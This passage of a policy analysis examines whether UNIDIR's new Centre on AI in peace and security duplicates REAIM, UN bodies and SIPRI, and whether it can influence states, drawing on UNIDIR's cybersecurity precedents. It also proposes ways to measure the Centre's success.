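An incident channel is more limited but could be useful quite soon. If an American drone lost its link over the South China Sea and its software steered it towards a Chinese ship, a quick message that the drone was malfunctioning might prevent a retaliatory strike. But the sender would first have to notice the problem, and the Chinese officers would have to believe the message. Fast systems may leave very little time for either. It would help if the two militaries agreed in advance on what counts as an incident, who must answer and what information the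 caller should give.

UNIDIR does not take part in these talks, though Geiss has urged the United States and China to address military AI. UNIDIR's research on cyberspace covers a similar system of contacts between governments. UNIDIR staff could draft a standard incident message and invite retired American and Chinese officers to test it in an exercise, but only the two governments can decide whether anyone answers the real calls.

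## Does the Centre duplicate other work on military AI?

The Centre's work overlaps with that of other bodies, mostly in practical guidance for governments and companies, which the REAIM summits and research institutes such as SIPRI also produce. It overlaps much less on how civilian AI affects war, because the UN has assigned civilian and military AI to separate bodies.

On the Centre's page, UNIDIR promises to complement existing initiatives in four ways:

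- providing continuity between talks that last a limited time;
- linking military, security and governance perspectives;
- making it easier for developing countries to take part;
- helping to turn principles into practice.

UNIDIR had good reason to address duplication. A year before the Centre opened, UNIDIR researchers Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) wrote in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* that initiatives in this field were "mushrooming". HCSS reports a concern among experts that overlapping efforts could entrench divisions between groups with different priorities.

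### The three REAIM summits

REAIM is the closest comparison. According to GCSP, the Netherlands created it to widen the discussion beyond autonomous weapons and to bring companies and researchers together with governments. Each summit has ended with a voluntary document for governments to endorse.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing at the time | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
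| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 of 96 attending | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

The Hague summit drew some 2,000 delegates and set up the Global Commission, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). In the Call to Action, governments agreed that humans should remain responsible for decisions when armies use AI. The hosts did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Israel was probably not the only participant that did not sign the Call to Action. TechSpot reported that it was, but Courthouse News counted twenty attending nations that had not signed by the end of the summit.

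The Seoul document went further on nuclear weapons. GZERO Media (2024) reported that its supporters pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China signed in 2023 but declined to endorse the Seoul document. A later Reuters story, which Dawn ran as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, wrongly gives the impression that China stayed out in 2023 too.

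The A Coruña document is more practical. In it, REAIM's supporters invite armed forces to keep audit trails, report incidents, review the legality of new weapons and consider naming a senior official for responsible AI. The document does not repeat the nuclear pledge.

Support for the third document has grown a little since the summit. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) now lists 45 countries. Nearly two thirds are European, and only four are African: Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal.

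The drop has several plausible causes. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, mainly blame worsening relations between the United States and its allies, which make governments reluctant to sign anything a great power might oppose. They also note that the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller than in Seoul. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) adds that the organisers lost momentum by postponing the summit from 2025.

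RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, rejects the idea that the UN talks drew support away from REAIM, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsor both. Their joint sponsorship is good evidence that the two countries did not intend a rivalry, but some other governments may still have decided that one set of talks was enough.

### Why Geiss spoke of a turning point

At A Coruña, Geiss told the plenary that REAIM was at an "inflection point". According to UNIDIR's account of the speech, he credited the summits with building momentum but said that, as UN processes grow, future efforts need coherence to be effective and use resources well. A more immediate problem was that the summit ended with no host for a fourth.

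Kenya will host the fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi on 7–8 April 2027, according to Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, made the announcement in June at UNIDIR's conference in Geneva, two days after the Centre opened, as Kenya News Agency's *Kenya secures hosting rights for global military AI summit* and other reports confirm.

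The venue was fitting because UNIDIR has advised every REAIM host so far. It also designed and ran the 2025 regional consultations, and its report on them, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), ends with a strategy for REAIM's next phase. UNIDIR is therefore well placed to keep the Centre and the summits from duplicating each other's work. But it also has an interest in the outcome, because it now advises REAIM while running its own platform for many of the same people.

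The Centre and REAIM have very similar purposes. In the A Coruña document, governments say REAIM's "distinct added value" lies in its mix of participants and its ability to develop and test practical ideas. UNIDIR could describe the Centre in almost the same words.

The Global Commission's final report helps to explain the resemblance. Of its five core recommendations, governments at A Coruña left out three, according to RSIS:

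- a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons;
- a permanent mechanism for dialogue;
- a central network of experts to share knowledge.

The Forum looks very much like the second, and UNIDIR's existing Expert Network resembles the third.

Independent experts had identified the gap, and no one had filled it. But governments had just passed up a chance to call for a permanent body. RSIS suggests they were wary of the resources a new platform would need. UNIDIR could go ahead with the Centre anyway because it relies on voluntary funding, though governments still bear the cost of sending people to its meetings.

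The Centre and REAIM differ most clearly in who attends. A Russian diplomat spoke at UNIDIR's conference in June, but GCSP reports that Russia has never been invited to REAIM and called it "destructive" at the informal exchanges. The United States skipped those exchanges but sent a delegation to A Coruña, and GCSP observes that it has not rejected REAIM the way it has rejected a UN role in governing AI. American officials may therefore be easier to reach through REAIM, and Russian officials through the Centre.

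### Two UN bodies that leave out military AI

The UN has also created two bodies on civilian AI. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, without telling governments what to do.

The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and others. It was launched in New York on 25 September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. The Assembly scheduled the 2026 meeting for Geneva and the 2027 one for New York. The co-chairs write a summary of each meeting.

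Neither body may deal with military AI. Their founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits the activities of both to "the non-military domain".

The drafts suggest that states meant the sentence seriously, although it is in the preamble, which normally gives background rather than instructions. In a UN General Assembly draft from June 2025, the exclusion covered only the resolution itself. A new draft in July extended it to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do.

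CADE's *UN launches first independent scientific panel on artificial intelligence* includes "security impacts" in the Panel's work. This does not necessarily contradict the resolution, since fraud and cyberattacks on hospitals are also security problems.

In 2024, states in turn excluded civilian AI from the UN General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*. Bruun and colleagues describe the result as a clear separation between civilian and military AI within the UN.

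The same AI model can have civilian and military uses. Suppose a company sells a language model to banks and hospitals, and a contractor then builds it into targeting software. The Panel could study how often the model makes mistakes for the banks, but not its military use. Diplomats in the military talks could discuss the targeting software, but might have no mandate to ask how the company trained a civilian product. The Centre's staff can study both the civilian product and its military use, because UNIDIR included civilian technology with military uses in the Centre's remit.

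UNIDIR could also avoid some duplication by starting from the Panel's annual report. UNIDIR's staff would not need to repeat the Panel's review of what the models can do, and could concentrate on what the findings mean for armed forces, which the Panel has to leave out.

### A divided vote in November

The civilian bodies have also become more contentious. The Assembly created them without a vote in August 2025, but it appointed the Panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast.

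In late November the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

Some opponents were not against a UN role. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft sought to influence a separate UN digital process before states had properly discussed it there. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Russia denied that the draft created duplicate processes.

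The vote therefore provides little information about military AI, but it shows that governments can support a UN body and still disagree about which committee should discuss it. UNIDIR avoids most of these disputes because it does not need a resolution to hold the Forum.

### A regional hub and a research institute

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security has a name very close to the Centre's. The University of Cape Town and the Global Centre on AI Governance launched it on 28 September 2025, nearly nine months before the Centre opened. Its three-year plan covers research, training and influence on policy (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*), and these areas are close to UNIDIR's three pillars.

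The subjects are different, however. Jonathan Shock, who helps lead the Hub's work, named election disinformation, surveillance and effects on jobs as urgent questions for African societies. Speakers at the launch also called for testing AI systems in African languages. Of these, only disinformation is clearly part of the Centre's remit, and a team in Cape Town probably knows more about African elections than one in Geneva. UNIDIR could reasonably leave that research to the Hub and use its results.

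The Centre's work overlaps much more with that of SIPRI, which has studied arms and conflict for 60 years and has its own programme on governing AI. SIPRI's *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Boulanin, February 2026) examines how armed forces buy AI. UNIDIR's report on the regional consultations, published the same month, also covers procurement and includes data on which assurances governments want before they buy.

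SIPRI and UNIDIR also do similar work with companies. SIPRI held a closed meeting of governments and industry on lawful military AI on 9–10 September (SIPRI, 2026). About six weeks later, UNIDIR was consulting companies on its industry framework. A company with few policy staff might struggle to prepare properly for both.

Some duplication in research is useful. SIPRI's researchers can question the influence of companies, as they did in November, more easily than UNIDIR, which is writing its framework with companies. If two institutes with different partners reach the same conclusion, governments also have more reason to trust it. Two sets of practical guidelines are less useful, because a defence ministry would have to work out which to follow.

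### How the bodies compare

| Body | Subject | Members | Powers | Rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM | Military AI | Governments except Russia, companies, researchers | Voluntary documents | A summit every 14 to 19 months |
| UN talks on military AI | Military AI | All UN member states, with outsiders attending | Resolutions that recommend | A vote each autumn, plus meetings |
| CCW expert group | Autonomous weapons | 128 states | Drafts an instrument by consensus | Mandate for 2027 and 2028 |
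| Scientific Panel | Non-military AI | 40 experts | Reports without prescriptions | One report a year |
| Global Dialogue | Non-military AI | Governments, companies, others | Discussion and a summary | Up to two days a year |
| African Hub | AI's effects on African societies | Two founding institutions and partners | Research, training, advice | All year, on a three-year plan |
| SIPRI | Arms and conflict, including military AI | Its own researchers | Research and advice | All year |
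| The Centre | AI in peace and security | UNIDIR staff, with an open Forum | Research, training, voluntary guidance | All year; no published schedule for the Forum |

Only the CCW group might produce a treaty, so the Centre's lack of binding power is normal for this field. The Centre differs from other efforts because it combines a permanent staff, a place within the UN and a remit that covers both civilian and military technology.

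### Do UNIDIR's four claims hold?

UNIDIR's claim about continuity is mostly fair. The REAIM summits are irregular, and the civilian Dialogue meets for two days a year at most. SIPRI also works all year, but it has no open forum comparable to UNIDIR's. The claim will be stronger if the Forum meets regularly.

States are also creating some continuity themselves. SIPRI's Blanchard and Bruun report that a First Committee resolution of 30 October this year mandates structured dialogues on military AI in Geneva in 2027 and 2028, where states are due to discuss what they want the talks to achieve. This leaves a smaller gap for the Centre to fill but gives it definite meetings to prepare for.

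The second claim, about linking different perspectives, is the most convincing. States deliberately excluded military AI from the civilian bodies and civilian AI from the first military resolution, and none of the other bodies in the table is responsible for connecting the two.

Developing countries do need help to take part. For his 2025 report on military AI, Guterres received submissions from 31 member states, compared with 73 for his report on autonomous weapons the year before. Bruun and her co-authors take this as a sign that states have less capacity to address the wider subject, or less developed positions on it. Zambia abstained in November because developing countries had no secure funding to take part meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue.

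It is less clear that the Centre will lower these barriers. Every state has a mission in New York, but some have none in Geneva, so the smallest countries could find a forum in Geneva harder to attend. UNIDIR does not appear to have announced travel funding for Forum members. The regional consultations are a more promising model because they are held in the regions themselves. Kenya hosted the African consultations in 2024 and 2025.

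The claim about turning principles into practice is the weakest argument that the Centre doesn't duplicate other work, because almost everyone in the field now has the same aim. Governments at A Coruña called for this work, SIPRI writes guidance, and the Global Commission has already advised companies. UNIDIR could still do it better than the others, but it would not be doing work that others have neglected.

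### Less fragmentation, or more?

The Centre brought UNIDIR's own projects together, but no other organisation seems to have closed or merged anything because of it. So far, it has given everyone else another body to follow and, with the Forum, probably more meetings.

This matters most for small delegations. In 2027, a diplomat who covers AI and weapons for a small country could have to attend the Nairobi summit in April, the structured dialogue and the CCW group in Geneva, and the First Committee in New York, in addition to the Forum and UNIDIR's conference. GCSP warns of "process fatigue" and notes that states of all sizes already struggle to engage properly with the UN's many working groups.

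GCSP's proposed remedy is a single UN working group, open to every state, as the main forum on military AI. GCSP says the Centre cannot substitute for talks between governments but can provide a stable place for discussion and preserve institutional knowledge. That seems right, although GCSP is based in Geneva and may favour institutions there.

Relying on a single forum would also be a serious risk. If it worked by consensus, one government could stop all work. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a separate initiative formerly led by the United States, shows how dependence on one forum could halt progress. Its supporters formed three working groups in November 2024, but all efforts to advance it paused after the US administration changed two months later. Some overlap between forums is reasonable because work elsewhere continued, which would have been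 impossible if the declaration had been the only forum.

The Centre probably adds slightly to the number of meetings without making the rules more fragmented, since it has no power to make rules. It would reduce fragmentation only if other organisers used it instead of building their own alternatives.

The REAIM summit in Nairobi will be an early test of whether the Centre duplicates other work. Harjani suggests that REAIM could create a permanent platform for talking to companies about responsible behaviour and AI safety, which is much of what UNIDIR has planned for the Forum. If Kenya and its partners set up a separate platform, companies will have two standing forums on the same subject. UNIDIR has advised every previous host, so it should have a good opportunity to suggest a shared forum.

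## Can a body without power over states change what they do?

A research institute can sometimes change what governments do by making it easier to take steps they already favor or at least don't mind. It has much less effect on a government that has decided to refuse. UNIDIR's cybersecurity work, the nearest precedent for the Centre, mostly fits this pattern.

UNIDIR could influence states in at least four ways:

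- It can supply definitions and draft ideas. A negotiator who needs a compromise by the end of the week may well use one that someone has already worked out.
- It can train officials from small delegations, who can then speak in debates they would otherwise sit through in silence.
- It can make national policies easy to compare, so that a ministry can copy a good rule from a neighbour or has to explain why it lacks one.
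- It can keep rivals in contact when formal talks stall, because officials can try out an idea at a research meeting without committing their governments to it.

As with UNIDIR's 2025 road map, influence of this kind is hard to prove. In April 2025 a UNIDIR researcher, Yasmin Afina, told an informal meeting of the Security Council that the Council should hold a session on AI and security every year (UNIDIR, 2025). South Korea convened a Council debate on AI that September. The debate may not have resulted from Afina's proposal, because South Korea had helped to organise the April meeting and so evidently already wanted the Council to discuss AI.

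The fair test is therefore what states would have done without UNIDIR.

### How the UN got a permanent forum on cybersecurity

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on cybersecurity in 1998. States then discussed the subject in a series of temporary groups, negotiating a new one whenever a mandate ended. They also disagreed about what should come next, as Mráz and Filipová (2026) describe in *Regular Institutional Dialogue*. France and its partners wanted a permanent body to focus on carrying out existing voluntary norms. Russia and others preferred another temporary working group and wanted to leave room for new rules.

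On 12 December 2022 the Assembly adopted a resolution from each side, the French text by 156 votes to 7 and the Russian one by 112 to 52. States could easily have ended up with two competing forums, but in July 2025 the open-ended working group (OEWG) that began in 2021 agreed by consensus on a single permanent one, the Global Mechanism. Supporters of a UN process on military AI would be very pleased with a similar result.

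### UNIDIR's part in the agreement

The best evidence for UNIDIR's influence is a closed workshop it held with Brazil and France on 14 June 2024, described in *Towards a regular institutional dialogue on international ICT security* (Mráz, Kastelic and Persi Paoli, 2024). Officials received a paper listing where states agreed and disagreed, then worked through fictional cyber incidents in small groups. UNIDIR sent an updated paper to delegates before the OEWG's July session, where states settled most of the new forum's design.

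Many participants wanted the forum to discuss threats, norms and law together, and the final design combines them. UNIDIR reported that the workshop had "brought participants closer to consensus".

The dates suggest a smaller effect. States had already agreed in 2023 to a single, permanent forum. The OEWG's Chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, circulated draft elements on 1 May 2024, six weeks before the workshop. The final design also lacks a working group on international law, which most participants had broadly supported.

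Pavel Mráz co-wrote both UNIDIR's 2024 paper and its later history of the negotiations. In the history, he and Filipová attribute the progress of those months partly to the Chair's guiding questions and partly to a UNODA report that compiled the views of about 40 states. That explanation does not mention the workshop, although UNIDIR published the history and they had good reason to include the workshop if they thought it decisive.

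States would almost certainly have created the Global Mechanism without UNIDIR. The workshop may have saved delegates some time in July by showing them which disputes remained.

### A directory of people to call

UNIDIR's role is easier to see in a smaller project, the UN's directory of contacts for cyber incidents. The dates come mainly from Dominioni (2026), in *Confidence-building measures*.

| Date | Step | Who took it |
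|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Mention national contacts in a report | Government experts |
| 2015 | Propose a directory | Government experts |
| August 2022 | Agree to create it | States in the OEWG |
| Early 2023 | Draft its rules | The OEWG's Chair |
| 2023 | Publish a study on how to run it | UNIDIR |
| May 2024 | Launch it with contacts from 92 states | UNODA |
| March 2025 | Hold the first simulation exercise | UNODA, UNIDIR and the UN's telecommunications agency |

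Regional organisations in Europe, Asia and the Americas already had similar networks. The PIR Center, a Russian research organisation, concluded in *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?* that the idea had been worked out in talks before the OEWG began. UNIDIR did not invent the directory or persuade states to accept it.

UNIDIR's contribution was practical and came late, with Dominioni's *Operationalizing a Directory of Points of Contact for Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (2023) and then the exercise. It can still matter, because an exercise can reveal whether officials know what to do in a real incident. UNODA tests the directory by emailing the contacts and asking for a reply within 24 hours, and an official might reply promptly without knowing this.

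By July 2025 more than 115 states had joined, according to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* (2025). That is about 60% of the UN's members.

### The policy portal

UNIDIR probably made the most difference with its Cyber Policy Portal, which describes the cyber policies of all 193 UN members and is available in the UN's six official languages. Governments would have published many of the policy documents anyway, but there is no sign that another organisation was about to collect them on this scale.

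Both UN cyber groups that finished their work in 2021 recognised the portal as a tool for building confidence, according to UNIDIR's *Technology to build confidence and transparency in cyberspace* (2021). UNIDIR made more than 100 updates to national profiles in the first half of that year and attributed them to growing cooperation from governments.

States also gave UNIDIR work to do. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG 2021-2025* (2022) reports that Mexico had proposed a survey in which each government would describe how it was carrying out the UN's cyber norms. Egypt, Timor-Leste and Costa Rica suggested that UNIDIR's portal could host it. The idea again came from governments, but they needed someone to build the tool.

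Its effect on policy is much less certain. UNIDIR's *Cyber Policy Portal Factsheet* (2024) reports more than 80,000 visits since 2019, or roughly 40 to 50 a day, and some of those visitors were presumably students and academics. Nobody appears to have shown that a government changed a policy after comparing it with others on the portal.

### Training and small delegations

The figures on participation look better. Women made 37% of the statements in the OEWG's first session, 55% in the sixth and more than half in every later one. The number of African states that spoke also rose markedly, and in some cases doubled. Dominioni and Persi Paoli write in *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions* (2026) that initiatives such as the Women in Cyber Fellowship "played a direct role" in these trends.

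UNIDIR has trained the fellows, so this is partly an assessment of its own work, but *Capacity-building* (Makumane and Martynova, 2026) lists Botswana, Chile, Colombia and the Philippines among the governments that also praised the programme. Digital Watch describes Australia as the fellowship's champion, so UNIDIR should share the credit with the governments behind it. Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway as cybersecurity became more important to foreign ministries.

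States can also speak without influencing the result. More states spoke in general discussions than in the sessions where delegates negotiated the reports. A newly trained diplomat may give a good speech during a general discussion in March and still have little influence over the text negotiated in July.

The Centre's Women in AI Fellowship closely resembles the cyber programme, and the precedent may be most encouraging for training. Training does not require rival governments to agree on anything, and a diplomat who learns how a targeting system works can use that knowledge in several talks.

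### Contact between rivals

The cyber talks provide little evidence on whether UNIDIR can keep rivals in contact, because the formal meetings never stopped long enough to leave a gap for it to fill. The OEWG met in March 2022, about a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The European Union, Austria and Denmark said the invasion undermined trust, but Russia and its critics still discussed the directory in the same room.

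Military AI may offer a better test, since the United States stayed away from the June exchanges. Yang reported that when Geiss spoke at Tsinghua University in Beijing that month, Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese army, said China and the United States should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe. A retired officer can speak more freely than a serving one, and former colleagues may listen to him. But Yang does not mention any American official at the event, so UNIDIR was in contact with only one side there.

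### Did states behave any better?

The Global Mechanism, the directory and the portal have all improved how states talk to each other, but there is much less evidence that states have become more restrained in cyberspace. When the Global Mechanism was agreed, the retired ambassador Paul Meyer wrote in *The Weaponisation of Cyberspace and a New “Global Mechanism” at the UN* that cyberspace was a "treacherous environment" with threats from states as well as others. A year later, at the Mechanism's first substantive meeting, delegations complained that state operations were becoming harder to distinguish from those of criminal groups, according to UNIDIR's summary, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

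Cyberattacks might have been worse without the talks, but I don't know of any way to measure that. The precedent gives reason to hope that UNIDIR can help states build a forum or a directory, but little reason to expect that armies will use AI more carefully as a result.

### Does dialogue delay binding law?

People who want a treaty on military AI can cite cybersecurity as a warning. After 27 years of UN discussion, states created a permanent forum that decides by consensus but adopted no new binding rules on their behaviour, although Iran, Pakistan and Cuba had asked for a binding framework in March 2022. A government that opposes such rules can attend every meeting and appear cooperative without conceding anything. The Centre's Forum could give governments the same cover just as weapons that choose their own targets are reaching the battlefield.

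A government could use the Forum in this way, but the delay in cybersecurity came mainly from disagreement between states. Dominioni and Persi Paoli name the dispute over whether to write new rules or carry out existing ones as one of three main obstacles. Governments also change sides depending on the subject. Russia wanted to keep open the possibility of new commitments on cybersecurity, but it opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons. Cancelling UNIDIR's meetings would not make Russia more willing to sign a treaty.

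A narrower version of the objection is harder to answer. Diplomats have limited time and donors have limited money, and whatever they spend on voluntary guidance can't go towards a treaty. UNIDIR could partly address this by doing work that treaty negotiators can use, such as testing draft limits on realistic missions. Campaigners should also watch for governments that cite the Forum as a reason not to negotiate elsewhere, though none appears to have done so yet.

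### Governments that want no UN role

The United States has some of the most advanced military AI and has rejected anything that might lead to UN control over it. If the Centre mainly influences governments that were already cautious, it could appear successful and have almost no effect on the wars where armies use these systems most.

The United States can evidently accept a permanent UN forum on a security technology if the forum cannot impose anything on it. In July 2025 it let the cyber talks' Global Mechanism go through by consensus, and about four months later the same administration voted against the military AI resolution. The cyber talks also show that states can reach agreement after years of rival resolutions.

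Many smaller armies will buy AI systems in the next few years, and guidance on testing or contracts could affect how they use those systems. But UNIDIR is very unlikely to change how American forces choose targets while their government opposes outside rules, and this is where the objection is strongest.

### Secret programmes

Most of the facts that would show whether soldiers control a weapon are classified, and governments with the worst practices have the most reason to publish only reassuring documents.

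Even on cybersecurity, UNIDIR has had to let governments decide what, if anything, to disclose to the public. No question in its *National Survey of Implementation* (2022) is mandatory. UNIDIR cannot see the answers officials enter online, and a government that wants to publish them has to email the finished document. This probably makes officials more willing to complete the survey.

One partial solution is to promote commitments that outsiders can check without seeing secrets. The contacts directory is a good model, because UNODA can tell whether a government has named someone and whether that person answers within a day. A similar directory for military AI incidents would not reveal how a targeting system works, but it also would not show whether the system works badly. It could therefore only supplement inspections or investigations, which UNIDIR has no power to carry out.

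### Donors and companies

Donors can influence an institute without dictating a report's conclusions. They can fund some questions and not others, and nobody will see the studies that went unfunded.

UNIDIR's cyber work gives some grounds for this concern. Ten governments and Microsoft funded it in 2024, and Singapore's was the only one of those governments outside Europe, North America and Australia. France helped fund the work and co-sponsored the June workshop, which discussed a dispute in which France had led one side.

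If France hoped to use UNIDIR to win the argument, it didn't fully succeed. The paper for that workshop was fairly balanced. In it, Mráz and colleagues set out the rival proposals and listed negotiating additional commitments among the possible aims. States also gave the new forum a name associated with neither side.

Readers cannot tell from a balanced report whether the choice of subjects was balanced too. UNIDIR already names the funders of its cyber work in its reports. For the Centre, it could also publish the research questions Forum members proposed and note which ones it took up and who paid for them. Outsiders could then see whether questions that companies dislike regularly went unfunded.

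### AI moves faster than the UN

Nearly 11 years passed between the first mention of national cyber contacts in a UN report and a working directory of them. An AI developer may release several generations of a model in two years, so by the time states agree on a rule, armies may be using systems that its drafters never considered.

States took seven years to agree on the directory after it was proposed in 2015, but it launched only 21 months after that. UNIDIR can do little to speed up political agreement, but it can shorten the time between agreement and launch by having a workable plan ready. It can also do its own research without waiting for governments.

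Some guidance also stays useful longer. A test designed for today's language models could be obsolete in a year, but a rule that a named officer must answer for each strike will still make sense when the software changes. The Centre would do well to put most of its effort into guidance that will last. It will still have to update its testing advice often, which is expensive for an institute that cannot plan its budget far ahead.

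### What money from opponents shows

The United States and Russia gave UNIDIR money after voting against resolution 80/58. They might have done so because they trust the institute, or because they like discussions that cannot bind them and a small donation is a cheap way to support those.

The second explanation fits Russia reasonably well, since Russia attended the June exchanges and opposed any binding result. It fits the United States less well, because a government that simply preferred talk would probably have attended too. The United States may have funded UNIDIR more for its research on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Each payment was less than 1% of UNIDIR's annual income.

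I take the donations as a sign that both governments tolerate UNIDIR, which is useful but falls well short of trust. Better evidence of trust would be a decision that carried some risk, such as sending serving officers to an exercise or continuing to donate after UNIDIR had published something critical of their armies.

### How to measure success

UNIDIR could easily judge its influence by attendance, which doesn't show whether any government did anything differently. In April 2025 it reported that more than 1,000 people had joined its AI conference online, but it later gave the figure as 6,000. Both numbers may be right if the later one includes people who watched recordings.

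The following signs would be more informative.

| Project | Easy to count | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Industry framework | Companies that sign it | Purchasing contracts that require it |
| Guidelines for national strategies | Downloads | Strategies that adopt a recommendation they previously lacked |
| AI, Peace and Security Portal | Visits | Governments that correct or update their own entries |
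| Training | People trained | Former trainees who draft or negotiate texts |
| Forum | Members and meetings | Distinctive wording from the Forum in a UN resolution |
| Contact between rivals | Rivals at the same event | A procedure that both sides agree to test |

Signatures on the industry framework will mean little unless companies have to promise something specific. It would be better for ten defence ministries to write the guidelines into their contracts than for 100 companies to sign the framework.

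UNIDIR also needs to compare governments it has helped with governments it hasn't, because some will improve their policies without its help. It could offer a workshop on the strategy guidelines to 20 interested ministries, choose ten by lot for the first year and invite the others a year later. If six of the first ten added rules on testing in that year and only two of the others did, the workshop probably caused some of the difference. The sample would be small, but this would still be much better evidence than participants' reports that they were satisfied.

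The cyber directory is a rough benchmark for voluntary participation. It started with 92 states and had more than 115 about 14 months later. States had already agreed to create it, so the Centre should expect fewer states to use tools that they haven't requested in a UN resolution.

The Forum's first realistic test is in autumn 2027, but a single year in which no delegation borrowed its wording would prove little. If two more sessions of the First Committee passed without a delegation using anything from the Forum, and no ministry could name a policy it had changed with the Centre's help, UNIDIR would have good reason to move the Forum's money into training. UNIDIR could publish its starting figures and the results it would count as failure at its event on the Centre's first six months.
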